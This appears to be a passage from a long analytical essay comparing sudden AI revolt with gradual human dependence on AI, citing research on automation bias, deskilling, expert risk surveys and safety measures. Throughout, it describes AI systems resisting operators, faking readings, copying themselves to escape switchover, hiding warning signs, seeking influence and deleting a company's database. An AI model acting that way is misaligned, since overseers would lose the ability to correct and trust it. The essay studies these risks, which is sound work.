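A rival of the same size has kept all 40 of its dispatchers. If the first company uses its savings to cut prices, the rival has to match the cut and loses nearly all its profit. It can then lay off its own dispatchers or slowly go out of business, even if its owner believes that people should check the routes.

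In the last step, taking the decisions back becomes impractical. The company has by now promised its customers one-hour delivery windows that only the software can plan for. Although the software's off switch has worked the whole time, to return to manual planning the company would have to break those contracts and recruit 34 people from a trade in which no one is being trained any more.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, the company's owner has lost control at one level and kept it at a higher one. She can't choose to run the business without the software, but she can still decide to enter a new market or sell the company. A single company in this position threatens nobody. The worry is a society where most companies, ministries and armies are in the same position.

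### Forster, Lem and Winner

The idea is older than computers. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, and a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food, music and conversation. When its services start to fail, they complain and then get used to each defect. Nobody understands the whole Machine anymore, so nobody can repair it, and they die when it stops.

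In *Summa Technologiae* (1964), a book of essays on future technology, the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem considered a society that lets a "black box" regulate it, a machine that steers well by rules nobody can state. He took this possibility more seriously than a robot rebellion, which he regarded as a myth. Krzanowski and Polak (2021), in *The Future of AI*, find similar warnings in *The Cyberiad*, Lem's comic stories about robot engineers.

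In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner added a mechanism he called reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their goals to suit the means they already have. The freight company does this when it starts to promise whatever its software can deliver. Winner also suggested that people should sometimes disconnect a technology to find out how much they depend on it.

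### Getting what we can measure

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, brought the idea into the discussion of AI risk with a 2019 essay, *What Failure Looks Like*. He thought a sudden takeover unlikely. In the first half, he describes machine learning making people much better at getting what they can measure, which gradually drifts away from what they want. For example, a police force can measure reported crimes more easily than actual crimes. If it lets a powerful system minimize the reports, the system may discourage victims from reporting crimes because that works better than catching burglars. People can correct one such failure, but Christiano expected that, with thousands of systems, they would find it increasingly hard to tell whether things were going well.

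The second half of the essay describes something closer to a revolt. Training can produce "'greedy' patterns that try to expand their own influence", as quoted in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). These patterns may behave well until a crisis, such as a war or a large cyberattack, and then fail all at once in a society that can't manage without them. So gradual dependence can also help bring about the active form of loss of control.

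The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh gave the contrast its usual names in a paper first posted in 2024. A *decisive* risk is a single abrupt catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An *accumulative* risk builds up through many lesser harms that weaken a society until some trigger makes it collapse for good. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes Kasirzadeh's main scenario as a combination of manipulation, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and lost trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. A country could probably cope with a week-long failure of its payment system if people had savings and believed official instructions. After years of job losses and fake announcements, the same failure might lead to riots and the collapse of the government.

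Kasirzadeh's scenario overlaps only partly with gradual dependence. Criminals and governments cause many of its harms using tools that work as directed, and it ends in a collapse that everyone would notice. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario that requires no collapse, and in which the economy may be growing faster than ever.

### Economy, culture and state

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why large institutions serve people at all, however imperfectly. Part of the reason is that people vote, strike and choose what to buy. But they think a less visible reason matters more: these institutions can't work without people. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending in the economy, and labour's share of national income has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI systems do most of the work, institutions will have less reason to look after people, and people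 will have less power to make them do so.

In the economy, earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. AI may be able to do the new tasks as well. Rising wages could be falsely reassuring. In one simplified projection in the paper, wages rise while people do the tasks that machines can't yet do, then collapse before automation is complete. Companies and students may also stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over, which would make people dependent on the machines sooner.

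The paper distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, perhaps because the state pays everyone an income, but they have less and less say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is booming. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces the same path from displaced labour to unaffordable necessities. Most of its remedies concern how society integrates AI and meets people's needs, rather than the AI systems.

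The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them, so one that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and read a growing share of what circulates, a harmful idea no longer needs healthy human followers to spread. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes slipped into a moody and manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies could fall into the same character after a few lines of prompting. The example is weak, because people did most of the spreading, and did it because they found Sydney entertaining.

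The paper compares a future government funded by taxes on AI companies with today's *rentier states*, which live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. Governments also have to be careful because human soldiers and police can refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated forces would remove that limit, and AI surveillance might stop a protest before it starts. If AI systems also draft and interpret the laws, citizens may need another AI system to find out what their rights are.

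Fixing a problem in one of these institutions can weaken another, even though people usually expect them to correct one another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. The income replaces lost wages, but citizens now depend on a government that no longer depends on their work or taxes. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

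Kulveit and colleagues' most doubtful claim is that institutions look after people mainly because they need them. Pensioners do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend a great deal on them, partly because they vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one through decades of large oil revenues. The researchers could reply that pensioners and Norwegians live in states that still need millions of other people to work, pay taxes and obey the law. That is true, but it means no historical case really tests their claim in either direction. The argument also depends on AI that can replace people in nearly every role, whereas the freight company came to depend on software that could do only one job.

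### What happens to people who rely on AI

Experiments can test the early steps. The best documented is automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's recommendations. In a study published in *Radiology* in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues at University Hospital Cologne asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected cancer. They showed the radiologists ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong.

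| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These radiologists were all free to overrule the machine. The more experienced ones did better, but even the most experienced group gave the right rating less than half the time when the machine's suggestion was wrong. The test did not measure how often real systems err, and a radiologist with a very accurate assistant might still do better overall than one working alone. But it does show that requiring a person to approve each decision guarantees much less oversight than it seems to.

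The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from a Polish study that Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025. Four centres had introduced an AI system that points out possible polyps during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the system was introduced. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

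The study was observational, so it can't establish that using AI caused the doctors' detection rate to fall by a fifth in three months. Their workload may have contributed. The centres carried out 734 examinations with AI in the second period, which raised the total from 795 to 1,382, and tired or hurried doctors may miss more. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Lost skill could explain that too, since the doctor still has to steer the camera and look carefully. A randomised study that kept the workload constant could separate these explanations. It would also help to know whether detection recovers after doctors work without AI for a while, because dependence requires a loss that is hard to reverse.

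### Models of lost skill

No experiment has followed a profession for decades, so recent work on the later steps relies on models. In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) model human capability and the share of work people delegate. They assume that learning requires practice and some existing capability, and that people forget what they don't use. After fitting the model to education, medicine, navigation and aviation, they report a critical threshold for catastrophic loss of capability at about 0.85 on the model's scale.

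A much simpler equation shows how such assumptions can produce a threshold. Let S be a profession's skill, from 0 to 1, and D the share of its work that it delegates:

change in S per year = 0.4 × (1 − D) × S × (1 − S) − 0.2 × D × S

The first term is learning. It grows with practice and with the number of skilled people to learn from, and slows down near full skill. The second term is forgetting. The rates of 0.4 and 0.2 are invented for illustration, and with them skill eventually settles at these levels:

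| Share of work delegated | Skill in the long run |
|---|---|
| 25% | 83% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 25% |
| 67% or more | 0 |

Delegating the first quarter of the work lowers skill by 17 points, which a manager may well accept. Moving from 50% to 60% lowers it by 25 points, and beyond two thirds the profession slowly dies out. At 90% delegation, skill falls from full strength to a tenth in about 15 years. If people then take all the work back, they need about 11 years to return to 90% of full skill, and they do the job badly for much of that time. Different rates would change the two-thirds threshold, and some professions may not behave this way at all.

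In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a working paper not yet peer-reviewed, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model a loss that no individual would notice in herself. In their model, good decisions combine a community's general knowledge with knowledge of the particular case. A programmer who works out why her code fails and posts the answer on a forum helps herself and everyone who has the same problem later. If an AI agent fixes the code, she saves an afternoon but posts nothing. The model has a tipping point in the stock of shared knowledge. According to the MIT Stone Center's summary, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off on balance, but very accurate agents do net harm because people stop making the effort that maintains this knowledge. If the model is right, making AI more reliable could worsen the loss of shared knowledge.

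*Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) models a junior researcher who chooses between a quick project with an immediate reward and a longer one with a larger reward later. AI helps an unskilled researcher succeed but prevents her from learning by doing. The temptation to use it can leave her worse off even if she never does, because resisting takes self-control. Yet in some cases, having the option to use AI leads her to acquire more skill. Such results depend largely on the models' assumptions, so the models are more useful for deciding what to measure than for predicting what will happen.

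### What foresight studies and experts expected

Germany's research ministry, the BMBF, considered the question before any of this evidence existed. Its Foresight Cycle II ran from 2012 to 2014, overlapping with SCETIST, and looked ahead to 2030. The project collected 60 social trends, described 11 fields of research and technology, and produced short stories connecting the two, including one about a computer as a work colleague. *The ambiguity of intelligent algorithms* (Braun, Zweck and Holtmannspötter, 2016) uses the project's findings to sketch two extremes for the world of work.

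In the first scenario, computers prepare important decisions, but people keep control because a person always evaluates the result and decides. In the second, autonomous systems replace human intuition because they are cheaper and because people can't take enough linked facts into account. Nobody expects most users to understand the technology around them any longer, and even specialists usually understand only parts of it. The article describes this as "a loss of control which they tolerate". For instance, a bank's algorithm might treat a borrower who is briefly short of money more harshly than a clerk who knows him would.

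In the favourable extreme, people evaluate the system's result and make the decision. People did the same in the mammography experiment, and its outcome makes that extreme look less secure. Braun and colleagues treat the boundary between their scenarios as fluid, and automation bias can move people from one scenario to another without any change in the rules.

In summer 2022, Pew Research Center and Elon University put a related question to a larger group of experts. They invited thousands of technology developers, business and policy leaders, researchers and activists to comment, and 540 replied. Elon University's *The Future of Human Agency* (2023) reports that 56% expected that the systems of 2035 would not be designed to let people easily control most technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. The other 44% hoped or expected that they would be.

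The organisers call this a "nonscientific canvassing". The respondents were not a representative sample of experts, and people who worry about the subject may have been more likely to reply, so we can't infer from the 56% majority what most experts thought. The question also concerned design and ease of use. Someone could answer "no" because she expected confusing privacy settings, without expecting humanity to lose control. The respondents also answered before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

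Many pessimists in Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency* argued that companies and governments gain little by giving users control, and that people value convenience and rarely use the control they have. Several expected other people, rather than machines, to end up in charge. The futurist Jamais Cascio thought the most common situation in 2035 would be people wrongly believing they are in control. They would choose freely, but only among the options a system offers, and some options would be missing because they were hard to express in code. In his essay, he adds that this matters much less if people can still choose something the system doesn't offer.

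### Counting who can decide

In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux says he began working with the mathematician Alvin Moon on how to measure human control, since people might lose it while believing they still have it. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions. Its basic unit is the *decisive coalition*, a group whose members can settle a matter if they agree. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

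A board of five that decides by majority shows why this is better than counting seats. Any three members can settle a matter, which gives ten minimal coalitions. Suppose the board replaces its human members with AI systems one at a time:

| Humans on the board | Human-only coalitions | Mixed coalitions | AI-only coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
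| 2 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

On a five-member board that decides by majority, replacing one person with an AI system leaves people with 80% of the seats but reduces the number of three-person majorities they can form from ten to four. After a second replacement, the three remaining people still hold a majority, but they can outvote the AI systems only if all three agree. This can happen even if no company gives software a formal vote, because two directors who always follow the same model's advice have much the same effect as two AI members.

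Moon and Boudreaux call replacing board members with AI systems *AI enfranchisement*, and reducing the number of people on the board *human disenfranchisement*. In the third route, *AI agenda control*, all five people keep their seats, but an AI system chooses which proposals reach them, as in Cascio's scenario. If it selects three of a hundred possible budgets, it may have made the most important choice before the board starts debating.

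The process ends when a single minimal coalition decides everything. That would also be true of a country under a human dictator, so it matters who belongs to the coalitions as well as how many there are. Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in areas such as the military and critical infrastructure, and regular checks on whether an organisation could still return decisions to humans. The freight company, for example, might plan its routes by hand one day a year, much as Winner suggested.

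### Is dependence harmless, slow or reversible?

People have long depended on technology, mostly to their benefit. Hardly anyone in a city, for example, could grow enough food to live on. When the Galaxy IV satellite failed in 1998, Americans couldn't pay at some petrol pumps or withdraw cash, because of a machine most of them had never heard of. Engineers restored the services by moving them to other satellites. A respondent in the canvassing said she let a navigation system choose her family's route to England, but not where to go on holiday. If people delegate only the means and keep choosing the ends, it is hard to see what they have lost.

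This is a good answer to anyone who thinks dependence is bad in itself. It works less well when ends are hard to separate from means, as when a health service adopts whatever targets its software can optimise. People who depend on a food supply have also depended on farmers, drivers and shopkeepers, who need paying customers. Kulveit and colleagues worry about losing this mutual need.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that adoption will be slow. A new method has to become a product, and organisations then have to change how they work, which usually takes decades. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners rebuilt them around electric power, about forty years after the first power stations. Adoption of AI is even slower in risky fields, often for good reasons. A widely used American program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection,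 did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in a hospital study. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI, and they expect institutions to have time to learn how to do it.

Aviation supports them. In 2009 an Air France jet flying from Rio to Paris lost its speed readings, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft, killing all 228 people on board. Investigators called for more practice flying by hand at high altitude, and in 2013 the American regulator urged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often. The industry noticed that pilots were losing a skill and sought to give them more practice without giving up the autopilot.

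But people can still become dependent on a system when adoption is slow, as they did over fifteen years in the grid example. Slow adoption gives them more time to respond, but it also makes each change easier to overlook. People can also expect adoption sooner than it happens. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon do better. Medical schools ignored him, and hospitals still need radiologists. If the schools had listened, hospitals would now depend on software that wasn't ready to replace the missing doctors. So far this supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since the institutions behaved sensibly. But medical schools had no competitor undercutting them with machine-trained doctors, and airlines could rely on a regulator that applied the same rules to all of them, while the freight company has neither advantage.

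Jedlička objects that accounts like those of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out people who organise and resist. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. The people AI displaces may be highly educated and good at organising. The European Union, with its stronger social protections, may absorb the shock better than the United States, so Jedlička expects regions to follow different paths rather than a single worldwide decline.

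Jedlička is right that a forecast without resistance is incomplete, but his own examples are less encouraging, since the machine-breakers had little lasting effect and mechanised mills prevailed. He also discusses lock-in, in which an early choice becomes too expensive to undo. Parliament set the standard width of British railway tracks in 1846, and Britain still uses it. Such lock-in is the last step of gradual dependence. On differences between countries, Kulveit and colleagues reply that states which hold back may become poorer and weaker than those that don't, which would leave the most power in the countries whose citizens have the least influence.

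The most hopeful objection is that AI itself could help. An assistant that really served its user could warn her that her skills were fading, explain a law that nobody else could understand, or represent her in negotiations too fast for a person. Millions of citizens with such assistants might notice the trend early and vote to reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues include such AI delegates among their proposals.

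This would largely solve the problem of people not noticing, provided that the assistants work for their users. Paul Saffo, another futurist in the canvassing, doubted that they would. He expected the people who manage AI systems to allow users "just enough agency to keep you from noticing your captivity". Even a loyal assistant wouldn't remove the pressure of competition. The owner of the rival freight company already knows she is giving up something valuable, and an honest assistant would have to tell her that keeping 40 dispatchers will ruin her. It could help her draft a rule requiring every freight company to keep enough trained dispatchers to run its network by hand. This would protect her from domestic competitors, but not from a foreign company that its own government had exempted.

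## How does sudden revolt compare with gradual dependence as a risk?

A government can spend money on stopping machines that resist their operators, or on keeping up the skills of dispatchers and grid engineers. To divide its budget sensibly, it would have to compare the two risks on one scale, which few researchers have tried to do. Two surveys asked experts to rate both risks along with many others, but the results of each depend heavily on how its scale works.

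### What 272 experts expected by 2030

Alexander Saeri of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and colleagues ran the larger survey, a Delphi study published in June 2026 as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They took 24 risks from an MIT catalogue and asked 272 specialists in 37 countries to rate the ones they knew about. Of these specialists, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

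For each risk, every expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was in the five years to 2030. Ten points on the top level meant a 10% chance of catastrophe, defined as more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or a comparable non-financial harm, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts did this twice, first assuming that nobody would take new measures against AI risks, then assuming that governments and organisations would take pragmatic, cost-effective ones. Saeri and colleagues didn't specify the measures, so one expert may have pictured safety tests and another a treaty.

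Neither revolt nor gradual dependence has its own category. Revolt belongs mostly under AI misalignment and partly under dangerous capabilities, a category that covers deception and self-copying but also people misusing AI. Gradual dependence belongs under both loss of human agency, where people delegate key decisions to AI, and over-reliance, where they trust it too much.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new measures | With pragmatic measures |
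|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| Loss of human agency | over 5% | 5–10% |
| Over-reliance | over 5% | 5–10% |

The study's text supports only a range for the last two rows. With pragmatic measures, all 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance, and only five exceeded 10%. Misalignment and loss of human agency were not among those five, so misalignment is at most four points ahead and may be slightly behind.

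The 9% also isn't the chance of a revolt, because one expert counted a coding agent that deletes a company's database as an AI pursuing its own goal. Another expected many narrow systems to each do limited damage, rather than a single superintelligent system to revolt.

Pragmatic measures lowered the figure for misalignment by eight points, one of the largest falls in the study. Misalignment may respond well to precautions, or it may have fallen so far because its high rating left more room to fall. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the two explanations.

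The experts' estimates are probably too high. Even exposure to toxic content kept an estimated 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, although one expert commented that toxic content alone was unlikely to cause one. The percentage scale may have inflated small estimates, as in FRI's survey of the public, and a few very worried experts can raise an average substantially. Of the 826 people the team is known to have invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. The experts also specialise in AI risk and have no record of accurate forecasting.

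MIT Sloan nevertheless describes the results as far above the usual limits for tolerable risk. The study cites American guidelines for dams, which call for action when a dam's chance of failing exceeds about 1 in 10,000 a year. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, or roughly 200 times that threshold. But engineers estimate a dam's chance of failing partly from records of floods and earlier failures, and nobody has such records for AI catastrophes.

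Over-reliance ranked 20th of the 24 risks by severity, but eighth when all the experts could choose the three risks that worried them most. Both questions covered the same five years, so the short horizon doesn't explain the difference. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may worry more about risks outside their own field, or that the severity scale doesn't capture something the experts care about. The second explanation seems especially plausible for over-reliance.

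### What five years and $100 billion leave out

The severity scale covers ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss, environmental damage and loss of privacy, but not losing the ability to do without a machine. An expert who expected hospital staff to be unable to question their software by 2030 would have had to express this as deaths, financial loss or violated rights. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to picture a catastrophe from an attack than one from a gradual social change.

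The short time horizon makes this problem worse. The grid operator in the first section took fifteen years to lose manual control. Experts assessing it after five years would have found lower costs, a reliable supply and engineers who could still run the system by hand, so they might reasonably have rated the harm as negligible.

One expert in the study chose loss of human agency as a top concern because the best opportunities to prevent the worst results might all fall within the next five years, even though the results themselves might come much later. A grid operator, for instance, has to train new engineers before the old ones retire. Neither the severity scale nor the list of top concerns measures this urgency, since both are based on when harm occurs rather than when people can still prevent it.

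A slow risk can score too low because the scale has no row for its main harm, but the $100 billion threshold can also make it score too high, because small losses add up. Another expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, their losses would reach $100 billion. An ordinary economic upheaval would then count as a catastrophe, even if society as a whole became richer.

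The threshold also hides how bad a revolt could be, because any harm above $100 billion, including human extinction, receives the same top rating. The price scale in *The Loss of Control Playbook* runs to $550 trillion, which is 5,500 times higher. Someone who thought revolt and dependence were equally likely to cause a catastrophe, as the Delphi study defines it, could still consider revolt thousands of times worse.

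### An older survey of impact and likelihood

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) assessed severity and likelihood separately in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*. The three worked at the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence staff, and their paper later appeared in the journal *Futures*. They asked AI researchers, risk analysts and members of online AI safety forums to rate 47 possible developments. They received 79 sets of answers on likelihood but only 42 on impact, which many respondents found harder to judge.

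| Development | Impact (0–100) | Likelihood (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves itself beyond human level within days or less | 88 | 45 |
| AI arms race between states | 86 | 67 |
| AI systems seek influence and resources | 84 | 65 |
| AI failures are the dominant risk | 68 | 74 |
| Structural change is the dominant risk | 58 | 61 |

The third row is close to a revolt, since the survey's definition includes systems that deceive people to prevent changes. The last row is closest to gradual dependence. It covers machines taking over decisions and subtly changing how society works, but also a greater danger of military escalation. Respondents therefore thought the two were about equally likely, but that revolt would be much more damaging.

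The likelihood scores can't be probabilities, although they look like percentages. Respondents gave 42 to advanced AI arriving in under 20 years, 66 to 20–40 years and 43 to more than 40 years. These scores add up to 151, but the probabilities of three mutually exclusive outcomes can't total more than 100%. Respondents were told to judge each development independently, so the score of 65 for influence-seeking means only that they found it more likely than a development they scored at 45.

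Kilian and colleagues also created a problem when they combined the scores by pairing developments and averaging their likelihoods. For example, human-level AI scored 51 and a competitive race towards advanced AI scored 55, so the pair scored 53. This made the two together seem more likely than human-level AI alone, which is the same error that Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters made about Poland. Averaging the impacts also fails to account for developments that are much more dangerous together than separately.

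Kilian and colleagues then sorted 1,120 pairs into four scenarios with k-means clustering, the method SCETIST had used. In one scenario, Accelerating Change, technology moves faster than institutions can manage, and corporations gain power at the expense of states. The researchers consider it one of the more plausible futures. In Emergence, which is closer to a revolt, systems suddenly become far more capable during an arms race and seek power. They rate Emergence as less likely than the other three scenarios but the most damaging.

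The survey only weakly supports the usual comparison, which treats revolt as a rare disaster and dependence as a common nuisance. Influence-seeking itself scored slightly higher on likelihood than structural change. Emergence scored as unlikely because it also includes a very fast takeoff, a non-Western origin and a deadline of 2042, none of which systems would need in order to resist people.

### Speed, warning signs and the way back

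A revolt can do its damage within hours or days, while dependence takes years to develop, but the time people have to respond matters more than the total duration. In the active version of the grid example, engineers can respond from the first false reading until the controller's copy is running on the backup server. In the passive version, they have most of fifteen years. They may still not act, because nothing happens in any given month that would justify it.

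A system that resists oversight may try to hide the warning signs. In the incidents of 2026, developers and testers took between three days and three months to notice what their agents had done. By contrast, nobody hides the signs of gradual dependence, such as shrinking training budgets.

Those signs are easy to find but hard to interpret. Suppose engineers used to reject 5% of a controller's orders and now reject 0.1%. Either the controller has improved or the engineers have stopped checking. The operator could test whether they still check by occasionally inserting an order it knows is wrong. Airports do this with baggage screeners, whose X-ray machines sometimes add a picture of a weapon to the image of a real bag.

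A revolt is potentially much harder to reverse than gradual dependence. If people defeat it, they can repair the damage and go on roughly as before, but if they lose, they may never get another chance. Dependence usually has no such decisive moment. People can go back at any time, although doing so becomes increasingly difficult. One expert in the Delphi study warned that over-reliance is extremely difficult to reverse once institutions have adopted it. That still leaves more hope than extinction does, and some dependence is worth keeping.

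It is also clearer who could stop a revolt. The developer can end a training run, and a cloud company can cut off access to its computers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* cites an older classification that sorts AI catastrophes by whose agency is involved, with categories for humans, AI, several agents and no agency. Gradual dependence comes close to the last category. Each freight company makes its own decision, and the whole trade can lose the ability to plan routes without anyone deciding that it should.

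Experts in the Delphi study gave developers of general-purpose AI and governments the most responsibility for nearly every risk. Their comments on dependence differed more. One expert held users primarily responsible for loss of human agency, while another blamed developers, whose designs determine how much autonomy people keep. A third held the organisations that deploy AI responsible for over-reliance, because they can ignore safeguards that work. All three could be right, which makes it easy for each group to wait for the others to act.

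### A ranking that flips with the horizon

A simple calculation shows how much the comparison depends on how far ahead one looks. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that each year there is a 0.1% chance of a revolt that would cost $20 trillion. The expected loss is then $20 billion a year. Suppose also that dependence costs $2 billion in the first year, through errors that nobody has the skill to catch, and that this cost grows by $2 billion every year. Over H years, the expected losses in billions of dollars are

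revolt: 20 × H

dependence: 2 + 4 + 6 + … + 2H = H × (H + 1)

| Horizon | Revolt | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $100 billion | $30 billion |
| 19 years | $380 billion | $380 billion |
| 50 years | $1,000 billion | $2,550 billion |

Which risk is more costly depends on how many years we count. Revolt is more than three times as costly as dependence over five years, but dependence is two and a half times as costly as revolt over fifty. In a study with a five-year horizon and a $100 billion threshold for catastrophe, revolt would have a 0.5% chance of qualifying and dependence would have none, because the losses from dependence don't pass $100 billion until the tenth year.

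This reversal depends on the assumptions. If the annual chance of a revolt is 0.3% instead of 0.1%, revolt still costs more after fifty years ($3,000 billion against $2,550 billion). If institutions respond after ten years, as airlines did when pilots began to lose their flying skills, and the annual cost of dependence levels off at $20 billion, dependence costs only $910 billion over fifty years. If a revolt means extinction, revolt outweighs dependence at every horizon in the table, using the Playbook's figure of $550 trillion for the loss.

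The last case is the strongest reason to put revolt first, but it holds only if a noticeable share of revolts would end in extinction and dependence could never lead to anything as bad. The forecasters discussed earlier dispute the first condition. Kulveit and colleagues reject the second, since they think people who have lost all economic and political influence might eventually struggle to obtain food.

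### How dependence makes a revolt easier

Each risk affects the other, although the calculation treated them as separate. Suppose the 0.1% annual chance of a successful revolt arises because a system tries to defeat its overseers in 2% of years and skilled staff stop it 95% of the time (2% × 5% = 0.1%). After a decade or two of dependence, the remaining staff might stop it only 60% of the time. The annual chance would then be 2% × 40% = 0.8%, eight times as high, even though the machines are no more capable or hostile than before.

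The grid example shows why the staff would do worse. In the first year, an experienced engineer might notice that the controller's reserve figure is too low for a mild Sunday in May. Fifteen years later, the people on call have never balanced the grid themselves and would be less likely to notice. The controller would also no longer need to fake a shortage to make a switchover look dangerous, as it did in the active version, because people's dependence on it would have made a switchover dangerous.

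An expert in the Delphi study described a similar combination, in which millions of agents interact in ways that nobody intended. By the time people see the problem, they rely on these agents too much to switch them off and investigate. The system doesn't need to resist, because people leave it running for their own reasons, and any misaligned agent among the millions stays on too.

With these numbers, ranking the two risks is not very useful. Of the 0.8% annual chance, 0.7 percentage points require both that people have become dependent and that a system tries to resist. That portion could be counted under either risk, and a government could remove it by preventing whichever condition costs less to prevent.

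Efforts to prevent a revolt can increase dependence. Nobody can read everything that tens of thousands of agents write, so developers use other AI systems to monitor them. METR, for example, needed AI agents to read the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack. As people delegate more of this work, fewer of them can tell whether the monitors are doing it properly.

### Measures that help against both

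| Measure | Against revolt | Against gradual dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Regular practice in manual operation | Makes it safe to use the off switch | Preserves skills |
| Deliberate errors to test supervisors | Shows whether they would notice false readings | Shows whether they still check |
| Tight limits on permissions | Leaves fewer ways to escape | Leaves some decisions with people |
| Instruments the system can't alter | Exposes false readings | Little effect |
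| Tests for deception and sabotage | May reveal a tendency to resist | No effect |
| Minimum staffing rules for a whole industry | Keeps people available to intervene | Stops competitors from undercutting one another |
| Competition policy and labour protection | Little effect | Slows the loss of influence |

Manual practice probably offers the most benefit for the effort of any measure in the table, since it also helps in a flood, a hacking attack or a software failure. Because organizations compete, it works best alongside a staffing rule that applies to all of them.

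Some measures give people time to respond to systems that act faster than they can. Kilian and colleagues cite the flash crash of May 2010, when automated trading helped push the main American share index down about 600 points in five minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange's software automatically stopped trading in one important contract for five seconds. No trader could have reacted that quickly. Such a pause works against a system that is merely fast, but a system trying to get around it might move its trades elsewhere.

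Better alignment reduces the risk of revolt but may speed up dependence, because people hand over more to a system they have good reason to trust. This is not an argument against alignment research, but a developer could solve alignment completely and still leave a country unable to run its power grid without the system.

In the Delphi study, power centralisation and inequality both stayed above 10% even with pragmatic measures, while misalignment fell below that level. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's own summary, suggests that problems caused by competition or the replacement of human labour may need competition policy and labour protection as well as safeguards built into AI models. Power centralisation and inequality are different from gradual dependence, since a few people could hold all the power and still control their machines. But they share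 some of its causes, and companies can't remove those causes by testing their models more thoroughly.

### Do revolt stories distract from present harms?

Some critics think the revolt scenario already gets too much attention. In March 2023, after thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors objected that the letter dwelt on imaginary future dangers. They wanted people to look at what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power.

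Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it but no less worried about present harms. In every group, people worried more about harms such as bias and misinformation than about human extinction.

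These are large experiments, and Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, so they couldn't choose the most convenient analysis afterwards. The results are good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry to share out. However, the experiments measured opinions shortly after people had read a few headlines, and years of films and news coverage might have a different effect.

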